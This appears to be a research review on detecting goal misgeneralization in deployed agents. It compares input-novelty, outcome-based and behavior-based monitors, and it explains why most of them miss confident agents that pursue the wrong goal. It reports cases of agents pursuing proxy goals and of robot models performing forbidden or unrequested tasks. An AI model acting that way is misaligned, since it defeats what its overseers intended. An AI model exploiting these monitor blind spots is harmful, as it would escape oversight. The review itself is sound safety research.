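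Danesh and colleagues blame the weak results on the simplicity of the rules, most of which compare one score with one threshold. Controllers trained on the test tasks did substantially better than the rules in 10 environments. But these controllers could learn more complex rules and could also learn from the test tasks and the expert, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. No monitor has the second advantage when the change is unforeseen.

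### Harder tasks are not conflicting goals

YRC-Bench tests goal misgeneralization only indirectly because most of its shifts make a task harder or introduce new objects. The grids get larger, the games move from easy to hard levels, and the robot arm has to handle new shapes and colors. Its CoinRun test also moves from easy to hard levels, without deliberately changing the coin's position to separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. The published version of *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the desired skill as recognizing when an agent is likely to fail in a novel situation. This description fits capability failures more easily than goal misgeneralization, because an agent with the wrong goal may be entirely capable of doing what it is about to do.

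DistShift, one of the grid worlds, shows that whether a test reveals a wrong goal can depend on the choice of shift. The decision-tree agent in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* learned the wrong goal in this grid when the goal was always at the top right in training. Its test levels placed the goal at random and varied the position of the lava. Danesh and colleagues describe their own test version as a larger grid with longer routes. An agent that had learned to head for the top right corner might pass that test with its mistake undetected.

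Some of the 19 environments may still contain accidental conflicts between goals. A robot trained on a fixed set of colors and shapes could have learned to rely on the wrong feature, as many of the maze agents did. However, the benchmark reports reward and the penalty for getting help but doesn't report which goal each agent pursued, so its results can't separate goal misgeneralization from ordinary failure.

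### No direct test since then

No later published experiment appears to measure how reliably or how early a monitor detects goal misgeneralization in a running agent. Benjamin Plaut, who worked on both the CoinRun test and YRC-Bench, notes in a research agenda that researchers have studied shift detection widely in settings such as image classification but less in agents, where he sees the greatest safety risks. The standard benchmarks for agents mostly add noise to observations or change the physics, such as gravity. These changes may make an agent fail, but they aren't designed to make two goals conflict.

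Later work on goal misgeneralization has mostly addressed it before deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods in environments, and Brown and Young predicted agents' choices in mazes. Neither study tested a monitor, but both the environments and the mazes could be used to test one, because the experimenters know which situations would lead an agent with the wrong goal to act differently from one with the intended goal.

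*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the closest recent experiment on language-model agents, tests monitors on an agent that serves simulated airline and retail customers. The monitors learn only from successful runs, then look for silent failures, in which the agent misses the customer's goal without causing an error or a crash. This category is broader than goal misgeneralization, because a silent failure can come from a wrong goal, a misunderstanding or stopping too soon. Timing also complicates this test. The researchers tend to label a step near the end of a run as the point of failure, so a rule that considers only a step's position, not what the agent did, can do well at locating the failure.

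## How can a monitor tell harmful shifts from harmless ones?

Most situations a deployed agent meets are harmless, including most that look new. If situations where two goals conflict are rare, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms. One response is to test for a drop in performance instead of for any change. This works well when someone records the true outcomes, but much less well when the monitor has to estimate them.

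### Two thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents play 100,000 episodes a day, and 50 of these are distinguishing situations, where the two goals conflict. A detector flags 90% of the 50 and 2% of the rest:

true alarms = 0.90 × 50 = 45

false alarms = 0.02 × 99,950 = 1,999

Only 45 of the 2,044 alarms, about 2%, are correct. For half of them to be correct while the detector still catches 45 conflicts, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.045% (45/99,950).

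Raising the threshold doesn't achieve this, because the detector then misses more conflicts. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with these two rates has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.77 and 0.87 for the best detectors for aerial photographs and the simulated spacecraft. When its threshold is raised until half its alarms are right, the 0.99 detector catches only 21 of the 50 conflicts.

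Counting daily alarms can reveal that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. If conflicts become ten times as common, the daily total rises from about 2,040 to about 2,440. The total normally varies by only about 45 from day to day, so the rise is obvious even though each alarm is still probably false. But a harmless change, such as new background art that raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.4%, produces almost the same total.

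### What reviewers do with mostly false alarms

At five minutes each, 2,044 alarms would keep 21 people busy for an eight-hour day. Hospitals have long dealt with alarms this unreliable. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of bedside-monitor alarms were false. Intensive-care nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or switched them off. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one intensive-care nurse described silencing any alarm that kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because the alarm for it was off.

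Doctors treat computer warnings in much the same way. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 warnings about drug interactions in one hospital, of which doctors overrode 92%. That figure doesn't show that anyone was harmed, since many such warnings are clinically inappropriate and doctors are right to override them. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that overriding can become a habit that extends to true alarms. Some evidence suggests that receiving more alerts makes this worse. A British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer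 than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and can't establish that the number of alerts caused these differences.

Reviewing an AI agent's episodes is a different job, so these figures are only a guide. Still, if reviewers dismissed 92% of the day's alarms at random, they would review, on average, fewer than four of the 45 true ones.

### Testing for lost performance instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a monitor that ignores change as such. The designers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly each decision turned out, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The monitor then tests two hypotheses:

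H0: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

H1: R_T > R_S + ε

R_S is the average loss under the original conditions, R_T is the average loss in use, and ε is the extra loss the designers will tolerate. The monitor can only estimate the two averages, so it calculates an upper bound U on R_S from a fixed set of labeled examples and recalculates a lower bound L on R_T after each new outcome. It raises an alarm when L > U + ε.

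An ordinary 90% confidence bound is wrong 10% of the time at a sample size chosen in advance, but a monitor that recalculates it after every outcome has another chance of error each time. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated such repeated checking, the false-alarm rate of the ordinary bound quickly exceeded 10%. Standard corrections for repeated testing kept the errors down, but they made the bounds weaker and the alarms slower.

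Their monitor uses a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however long the monitor runs. It can be built with the same fair-game argument that sets the threshold for CUSUM. Suppose a CoinRun agent ordinarily misses the coin in 2% of levels, U is 4%, and the designers tolerate another 6 percentage points, so the limit is 10%. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the agent is missing more than 10% of coins. Each miss triples the gambler's money, and each coin collected multiplies it by 7/9. At a miss rate of exactly 10% these bets are fair, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. If the true rate is 10% or less, the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, so a monitor that raises an alarm at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

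After three misses in a row, the gambler has $27. If the coin moves and the agent starts missing it in 80% of levels, the alarm comes after about four levels on average. A full confidence sequence is built from bets like these against every possible value of the average loss. Its lower bound is the smallest value the bets have not yet ruled out.

This procedure doesn't measure how the agent moves or how unusual the level looks, so an agent that jumps flawlessly past every coin has the same record of misses as one that falls into every pit. The test therefore detects goal misgeneralization as readily as incompetence, but someone has to watch the agent to tell which it is.

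The tolerated loss ε separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. The type of shift isn't enough to tell them apart, as one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations shows. In it, a classifier separates two overlapping classes, and only the first class's share of the data changes. The error rate is about 13% at the original share of 25%, but it rises to 26% if the share rises to 75% and drops to 9% if the share falls to 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran a test for any departure from a stable distribution. It behaved much the same during a slow harmless drift as during a slow harmful one, even though its score used the true labels.

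An experiment on real images used a network trained to read handwritten digits, with ε set at 10 percentage points and distorted digits supplied in batches of 50. Over 50 runs with each kind of distortion, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful. That is arguably the mildest of the distortions to a human eye, and blurring or a zigzag drawn across the digit looks much worse.

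### Where the average hides the failure

An average can hide rare failures. If the company's agents fail in all 50 of the day's distinguishing situations, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. A test with ε set at 5 points will never raise an alarm, which is correct under its own definition of a harmful shift. Setting ε to zero doesn't help much. If 1% of episodes fail for ordinary reasons, the extra failures raise the daily count from about 1,000 to 1,050, while chance alone moves it by about 30. Designers can assign a rare failure a larger loss, or run a separate test on the episodes where it could occur, but both require some idea of which failure to expect.

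Averaging also delays the detection of changes that come late in deployment. When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, which is the average expected loss since deployment began. Suppose the CoinRun agent plays 10,000 levels with 2% misses before the coin moves. The running average then needs more than 1,100 further levels to climb above 10%, compared with four levels for the gambler who started when the coin moved. Podkopaev and Ramdas's remedy is to start a new test at every observation, as CUSUM in effect does. This no longer guarantees a low probability of ever raising a false alarm, only a long average time before one (the average run length). *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead tests the current risk, also by betting.

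Agents are also harder to monitor because the rewards within an episode depend on each other. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. They therefore treat each episode as one observation, and use recorded episodes to measure how much each step's reward varies and how rewards at different steps vary together. Their score is a weighted sum of the rewards that gives more weight to steps where the reward is usually steady. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and both averages fall by the same amount. An unweighted sum needs 2.8 times as many episodes as the weighted sum to detect the fall equally well.

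Greenberg and Mannor tried this weighted reward test on simulated robots after changing conditions such as gravity and mass. It detected the loss of reward faster and more often than three alternatives, in some cases by orders of magnitude. These changes make an agent clumsy and don't set two goals in conflict, but a reward test doesn't need to tell these cases apart. The weighting would add nothing in CoinRun, where the only reward comes at the end, but it could help in keys and chests, where the agent earns reward throughout the game.

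### Estimating the errors when nobody records them

All these tests need true outcomes, which in deployment often arrive late or not at all. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces true outcomes with the output of a second model, trained on labeled data to predict the size of the first model's error on a given input.

Such estimates are usually poor, so the method asks little of them. It doesn't average the estimated errors. It only uses them to sort inputs into those with probably high error, which it flags, and the rest. The designers choose the cutoff on labeled data so that few of the flags are wrong. In use, the monitor tracks the share of inputs flagged and subtracts the share that were wrongly flagged in the labeled data:

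share with high error ≥ share flagged − share wrongly flagged in the labeled data

Suppose 2% of the labeled inputs were wrongly flagged, and the monitor now flags 30% of inputs. If wrong flags have not become more common, at least 28% of inputs now have high error. A confidence sequence accounts for chance variation, and the alarm works as before.

Amoukou and colleagues tested this on about 7,300 artificial shifts in four tables of data, on subjects such as house prices and bicycle rentals. The estimators explained only roughly 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors, yet the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its detections were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of those detections were false. On natural shifts between US states and years in census data, the method caught only 48% of the harmful shifts, but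 only about 2% of its detections were false.

The condition about wrong flags held in about half of these cases, and the violations were small in most of the others. This is reassuring about false alarms, but the condition does not limit missed errors. If the estimator never flags the inputs the model now gets wrong, the condition still holds and the monitor raises no alarm.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) drops the second model and uses the first model's own uncertainty, 1 minus its highest probability, as the stand-in for its error. Its guarantee requires a similar condition, that wrong flags in use don't exceed those in the labeled data plus the errors the monitor misses. The monitor misses confident mistakes, so the more of them a model makes, the more easily it satisfies this condition. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor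 that never raises an alarm also meets it.

### Would the estimator share the agent's mistake?

An error estimator learns from episodes with known outcomes. If these come from the original CoinRun training, the estimator could learn that reaching the end of the level means success. It would then predict success for an agent that runs past a coin in mid-level, because, like the agent, it would not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. This is an inference, since none of the experiments with these methods involve an agent with the wrong goal, but several lines of evidence support it.

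The closest example in an agent is the critic that Langosco and colleagues studied in CoinRun. Its estimates of future reward did not discernibly depend on the coin. An estimator that shared no network with the agent might do better. It might also learn a different wrong goal from the agent's, as the critic did, and the mismatch could then trigger an alarm by luck.

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested the idea on image classifiers in *On the Efficacy of Generalization Error Prediction Scoring Functions*. They paired each of ten classes, such as "airplane", with a handwritten digit and joined a digit to each photograph, so a network could do well by reading the digit and ignoring the photograph. They then randomized the digits and estimated the network's accuracy without labels in three ways: from its confidence, from how often its answer stayed the same after small changes to the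 image, and from how often separately trained networks agreed with it. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates were from the true accuracy, for different rates at which the digit had matched the class in training.

| Digit matched the class in training | Confidence | Stability under alteration | Agreement between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 4 | 24 | 13 |
| 99% of the time | 25 | 56 | 51 |
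| Always | 79 | 87 | 85 |

A network that relies only on the digit is right about 10% of the time once the digits are random, so an estimate of its accuracy can be off by at most about 90 points. The estimates in the bottom row are off by nearly that much. For the same networks, all three methods were accurate to within 0.3 points when the digits still matched. With random digits, agreement between networks failed as badly as the other two methods because the networks had all learned the same shortcut.

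The same three methods were much more accurate on photographs with ordinary damage such as fog and blur. The confidence estimate was off by about 2 to 7 points and the agreement estimate by about 1 to 5. This contrast resembles the one between capability failures and goal misgeneralization. A network tends to have low confidence in its answer when fog obscures the image, but it has high confidence when it relies on the wrong cue and that cue is clearly visible.

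These are classifiers, and none of the three methods is a trained error estimator like the one Amoukou and colleagues use. But Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that unlabeled data can't determine a model's accuracy without assumptions about the shift. Even perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs doesn't determine the correct answers for those inputs. In CoinRun, the training record and the images of moved coins would be exactly the same if the designers had wanted the agent to go right all along, and in that case the agent would be making no mistake. A monitor therefore can't tell from those data which goal the designers had in mind.

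### A small share of conflicts makes a large difference

The argument weakens once the labeled data include even a few distinguishing situations. According to Garg and colleagues, a monitor can estimate accuracy if the correct answer to each input stays the same and every kind of new input already occurred in the labeled data. It then only has to reweight the old results. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labeled levels have the coin in the middle, and the agent misses it in 80 of them. If such levels later make up half of all levels, the monitor can predict, without observing any new outcomes, that the agent will miss the coin in about 40% of all levels from this cause.

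Garg and colleagues' own, simpler method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of labeled examples below it equals the model's known error rate. The share of new examples below that threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. They prove that this works in a toy problem where a classifier relies on a misleading cue, however often the cue fails later, as long as the cue sometimes failed in the labeled data. If it never did, the classifier may have no errors from which to set the threshold. On real images and text, the estimates were typically within about 6 percentage points of the true error rate, but they were off by as much as 18 points on datasets with unfamiliar subgroups.

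The experiment by Amoukou and colleagues on photographs of faces fits this pattern. Their classifier did badly on blond men because of a misleading correlation in the data. When blond men became more common, the monitor detected the harm nearly as fast as a version with access to the true errors. But its estimator had trained on a random sample of the same collection, which included blond men whom the classifier had misclassified. Estimators should therefore be most useful in cases like those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where the agent learned the wrong goal despite some conflicts in training. An estimator can learn from the failures in those records, but it could not learn to predict such failures from records without any conflicts.

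### Correcting many guesses with a few true outcomes

Often the designers can afford to check some outcomes but not all of them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines the two kinds of data. A second model supplies guessed labels for a large batch of inputs, and people supply true labels for a small one. In its simplest form, the estimate of the average loss is

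loss on the large batch by guessed labels + (loss on the small batch by true labels − loss on the small batch by guessed labels).

The part in brackets measures the error in the guesses and, on average, removes it. Suppose the second model makes the same mistake as the agent and estimates that 5% of episodes fail. Its estimate for the small batch is also 5%, but people find that 45% of those episodes failed. The correction adds 40 points, raising the overall estimate to 45%.

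This estimate is right on average even when the guesses are bad, so the method needs no assumption about wrong flags. Good guesses only reduce the noise, which makes the method faster. The full method also weights the guessed losses by how well they have tracked the true ones. If the estimator can't detect the failure, the weight falls toward zero and the monitor goes back to using true labels alone.

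The combined method raises alarms only modestly sooner than the test with true labels alone. In one experiment, the monitor received one labeled and 15 unlabeled images per step while noise in the images gradually increased. The true average error crossed the tolerated limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the test with true labels alone did so at about step 800, while the unlabeled test by Schirmer and colleagues never raised one. With a language model answering questions that became harder, the error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The image experiment allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high, and a stricter limit would delay all the alarms.

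For goal misgeneralization, protecting against an estimator that mistakes another goal for the intended one matters more than saving 30 or 40 steps. But this protection works only if the people who check outcomes judge them by the intended goal. If they count reaching the end of the level as success, the true labels will contain the same error and the correction won't remove it.

Rare conflicts remain a problem because a random sample misses most of them. If reviewers check 2,000 of the company's 100,000 daily episodes at random, they will see one of the 50 conflicts on average. They can use the detector to choose which episodes to check, even though it was nearly useless as an alarm. If they examine half of the 2,044 flagged episodes and 1% of the others, they will see about 22 conflicts for about the same workload. They then have to count each flagged episode they check twice and each unflagged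 one 100 times to keep the estimate of the failure rate unbiased. The statistical test would need adapting to these weights, and one unflagged failure in the sample would add 100 to the day's estimated total.

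## Does watching the agent's behavior work better than watching its inputs?

In robot experiments, several monitors that watch behavior work better on unfamiliar tasks than monitors that look for unfamiliar images. However, most of these experiments test whether monitors can detect incompetence, and an agent with the wrong goal can act as smoothly as one with the right goal. To tell the two agents apart, a monitor has to compare what the agent is doing with what its designers intended.

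### Competence looks the same for both goals

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues relies on a test of behavior. The test compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. Either the agent is pursuing a goal, or it is a "device" that follows fixed rules, such as turning left at a wall, without aiming at anything. An observer knows neither the goal nor the rules, so each explanation averages over many candidates:

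p_agent(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) · prior(R)

p_device(path) = Σ_d p(path | d) · prior(d)

Here R is a candidate goal, d is a candidate set of rules, and the prior is the weight each candidate has before the agent moves. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little of the true reward in the new conditions and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its paths.

The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid and scripted paths instead of trained agents, so it checks the formula and not a real policy. The candidate goals were the squares the agent could reach, all weighted equally. In the table, a lower −log p means a better explanation.

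| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The path to the old place is about 8 million times (e^15.9) as probable under the goal-directed explanation as under the mechanical one. The path to the moved goal gets the same final score. Only the wandering path looks mechanical. A test of competence can therefore identify a capability failure, but it can't distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. In the definition, only the true reward distinguishes the two goals.

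A monitor that receives the true reward can use outcome-based tests and skip the question of goals. Without the reward, it has to infer which goal the agent is pursuing. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate:

p(R | path) ∝ p(path | R) · prior(R).

Suppose a mouse in a maze makes the best move toward its goal 92.5% of the time and each of the three other moves 2.5% of the time. At a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, a move toward the corner is 0.925/0.025 = 37 times as probable if the mouse is heading for the corner as it is if the mouse is heading for the cheese. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, two such moves raise the odds that it is heading for the corner to 1,369 to 1. The evidence accumulates almost as fast per step as the coin-checking monitor's evidence did per episode.

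Until the routes to the two goals diverge, the agent would make the same moves under either goal, so its moves don't change the odds. The inference also needs a list of candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The concept of goal-directedness is also contested. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioral tests and tests of a network's internal workings.

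### What robot monitors measure

Robotics has the most developed behavior monitors, mainly for models that learn by imitating demonstrations. Many of these models are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. A monitor can use the model's inputs, its internal activations or its actions.

Input-level monitors usually measure novelty. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, include one in their system, FIPER. They train a network to copy the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed, using only observations from successful runs. The copy is accurate on familiar observations and poor on unfamiliar ones, so the copying error serves as the score. (FIPER applies this to features from the robot model's own image encoder, so the line between inputs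 and activations is not sharp.)

Monitors that read a model's activations can measure novelty, but they can also be trained to predict failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to do this using activations recorded in successful and failed runs.

Action-level monitors use the robot's plans. Many of these robots plan several movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. FIPER samples many plans at once and measures their entropy, which is high when the plans differ. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes STAC, which compares successive plans where they overlap in time and adds up the differences. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right gets a high score. STAC is part of a system named Sentinel.

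A progress monitor estimates how much of a task remains and compares this with how much should remain by now. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, read the estimate from the robot model's activations. They label each step t of a successful run of length T with the share of time left, 1 − t/T. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that wᵀz + b predicts that share from the activations z. The score in a new run is

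score = (wᵀz + b) − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If μ is 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. An estimate of 0.8 gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is running late. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score and never sets off the alarm.

### New tasks defeat the novelty monitors

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared these methods on 600 simulated runs of one robot model across six tasks, and half of the runs were failures. They also trained the monitors on three of the tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones. FAIL-Detect is an earlier family of novelty monitors.

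| Monitor | What it measures | All tasks known to the monitor | Tasks new to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, images | Novelty of inputs | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| FIPER, observation part | Novelty of inputs | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FAIL-Detect, activations | Novelty of activations | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| SAFE, simpler version | Resemblance to earlier failures | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress probe | Lateness | 0.91 | 0.90 |
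| FIPER, action part | Disagreement between plans | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| STAC | Change between successive plans | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The robot model had trained on demonstrations of the tasks in the last column, so those tasks were new only to the monitors. The novelty monitors did badly because an unfamiliar task looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot is doing it well. Performance fell as far for monitors that measured novelty in the activations as for those that measured it in the images. The monitors that kept working measured how the run was going. Using actions didn't guarantee a good monitor either, since STAC did no better than guessing.

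Other experiments gave broadly similar results, although the numbers vary a lot between robots. In *SAFE*'s tests on four combinations of robot model and task collection, an adapted form of FIPER's copying method fell from 0.75 to 0.66 on held-out tasks, while SAFE fell from about 0.82 to 0.78. STAC, using 10 sampled plans instead of the original 256, scored about 0.84 with one robot model and 0.47 with another. In STAC's own paper, Agia and colleagues changed the size and shape of a box that two robots had to close. STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm on 93% of the successes, while three monitors based on similarity to familiar images flagged every successful run.

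Detectors that are good at spotting change can also be poor at warning of danger. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm to pick up a box, then made the box larger, heavier, round or moving, or placed it near the edge of the table. Three novelty detectors separated altered episodes from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of about 0.90. The researchers then counted an alarm as correct only if stopping the arm at that point could still have prevented a dangerous drop. By this standard, the detectors raised a timely alarm for 52% to 65% of all dangerous drops on average, with false-positive rates of 81% to 85%. No detector could have helped prevent some of the missed drops, since stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops with the moving box. The arm still completed the task in 82 of 100 episodes with the heavy box, so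 much of what the detectors flagged was harmless.

### How much of this is just a timer?

Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, because a successful run ends when the robot finishes its task. Römer and colleagues found that monitors that add up scores over a whole run detect failures mainly by this extra length. The progress probe also benefits from it. Once a run passes the average length μ, the expected share remaining falls below zero, so the score rises at every further step even if the activations don't change. A plain timer would have the same advantage, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare the probe with one, so some of the probe's 0.91 may come from elapsed time rather than the activations.

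The probe's alarms also came fairly late. With the threshold set to flag 5% of successful runs, it had caught no failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% halfway through and 64% by the end. The average alarm came 60% of the way through, and the paper's formula for this average excludes failures the probe never caught. A version of SAFE that keeps a memory of earlier steps had caught 37% of failures by halfway.

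On a real robot arm, the probe's AUROC for separating failed steps from normal ones averaged 0.78 over six tasks. Its lowest score was 0.26, well below chance, on pouring coffee beans without spilling them. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a spill can happen even when the robot's actions are ordinary, and that it occupies only a small part of the image. Yet the AUROC for the same task was 0.84 when the probe had trained only on other tasks. With 20 runs per task, neither figure is very reliable. Their explanation is still plausible, and it is relevant to wrong goals because a robot can make all the usual movements on time and produce the wrong result.

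### Confident failures

FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the robot's plans are inconsistent. This cuts false alarms, because a robot that handles a new situation well usually has consistent plans. In five robot tasks, FIPER flagged 91% of failures and 35% of successes. When Römer and colleagues let either signal alone set off the alarm, FIPER flagged every failure but also 95% of successes.

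FIPER's combined alarm assumes that a failing robot is uncertain, but an agent with the wrong goal may not be. The CoinRun agent, for example, rarely asked for help when it met a coin in the middle of a level. With such an agent, the uncertainty condition would suppress a correct novelty alarm. This is an inference from FIPER's design, since no one has run it on an agent of this kind.

Sentinel has a separate check for confident failures. Agia and colleagues distinguish erratic behavior from failures of task progress, in which the robot acts consistently but doesn't do its job, such as when it confidently puts an object in the wrong place. STAC caught only 44% of the failures in tests designed to produce this second type. So Sentinel also sends video of the run and a written description of the task to a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. Together, STAC and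 the model caught 93%, but false positives rose by 7%.

That written description could be very useful against goal misgeneralization, because it gives the monitor a statement of the intended goal that doesn't come from the agent's training runs. A judge given the description "get the coin" could flag an agent that runs past one, whereas a judge given "finish the level" would make the same mistake as the agent. But Sentinel's tests don't establish this, because the failures its video judge caught were mostly conspicuous, such as stalling or drifting away, rather than skillful completion of a different task.

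### Which wrong goals would a progress monitor catch?

A progress probe learns from successful runs. In the original CoinRun training, every successful run brought the agent closer to the coin and to the end of the level at the same rate, so the probe could learn to measure either distance. If it learned distance to the end of the level, it would show normal progress while the agent ran past a coin.

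Suppose a successful level takes 100 steps on average and the alarm threshold is 0.3. The agent passes a coin at step 50, when the probe's estimate and the expected share are both 0.5, so the score is zero. It reaches the wall at step 100, when both are zero. The level doesn't end, because the agent hasn't collected the coin, and the expected share keeps falling below zero. The score passes 0.3 just after step 130, about 80 steps after the agent missed the coin.

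Even this late alarm depends on information about the outcome. The clock is still running only because the game hasn't recorded a success. If a deployed system ended the task when the agent reached the wall, the run would finish on time and the monitor would raise no alarm.

The same reasoning applies to other cases of misgeneralization. Nobody has tested a progress monitor on these agents, so the entries in the table are predictions.

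| Case | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moved cheese | Alarm after the mouse has passed the cheese | The mouse reaches the corner on time, then has nothing to finish |
| Surplus keys | Alarm possible before the agent opens the last chest | Collecting useless keys takes time, but the probe may count keys as progress |
| Misleading partner | Probably no alarm | The agent visits spheres at its usual pace |
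| Robot performing a different practiced task | No alarm until the task should be over | The robot works at its usual speed |

A progress monitor should therefore work best when pursuing the proxy goal stalls or slows the agent's progress on the intended task, and worst when the proxy takes no longer to reach than the intended goal. If the proxy is quicker to reach, the agent runs ahead of schedule, which the score does not count by design.

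Conflicts in the training data could help here, as they do for error estimators. If some successful runs had the coin in the middle of the level, distance to the end would no longer predict the time remaining in those runs. The fit would then favor distance to the coin, provided the activations contained that information.

A related tool for language models, the process reward model, scores each step of a model's reasoning. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics and supports using it to check individual steps, but doesn't show that it detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long run.

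### Robots that complete the wrong task

Recent robot models often carry out tasks nobody requested, so this kind of failure isn't confined to video games. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. Jang, Choi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who changed the object named in the instruction. Four models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

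*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) reports the most direct test of monitors on a robot that carries out forbidden tasks, which the paper calls an instance of goal misgeneralization. The robot model OpenVLA had learned ten tasks in one scene, such as putting a bowl on the stove, from instructions that never contained a negation. When the instruction forbade a task, the robot did it anyway in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled in the other 25. It completed 78% of tasks under ordinary instructions, so the word "not" made no detectable difference to the completion rate.

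A monitor of action uncertainty flagged 21% of the forbidden runs, at a threshold meant to flag no more than 10% of ordinary ones. The researchers also trained a goal probe, a classifier that predicts from the activations which of the ten tasks the robot will carry out. Its score compares the most probable task outside the permitted set with the most probable outcome inside it:

score = max log p(forbidden tasks) − max log p(permitted outcomes).

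This method is a practical version of inferring the agent's goal and checking it against what the designers intended. It flagged all 95 forbidden runs, but also all 25 stalls, because the activations reflected whichever task the instruction named. A rule that searched the instruction for the word "not" would have done as well.

The goal probe was more informative when the researchers changed the instruction mid-run. The robot followed the new instruction only 35% of the time. The table shows how well each monitor separated 17 runs in which the robot completed a wrong task from runs in which it complied.

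| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Goal probe on activations | 0.96 |
| Goal classifier on images and the instruction | 0.93 |
| Success probe on activations | 0.75 |
| Uncertainty of actions | 0.67 |

The success probe used activations from the same layer as the goal probe but predicted whether the run would succeed. The goal probe, which predicted the task itself, worked better, at least in this small sample. The robot mostly disobeyed by stalling, and some pairs of tasks were much harder to switch between than others. When Srivastava and Aqlan compared runs within the same pair and included the stalls, the goal probe scored 0.88. A rule that used only the moment of the switch scored 0.76, and the difference could be due to chance.

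The classifier that used only images and the instruction did about as well as the goal probe. Both are inputs, but the images show the arm, so they also record the robot's behavior. Unlike the novelty monitors, this classifier was trained to predict which task the robot would complete, and it had a specification to compare with the prediction. It also had labeled examples of all ten tasks. The designers of CoinRun would have needed to think of "go right" as a possible goal before they could train such a classifier.

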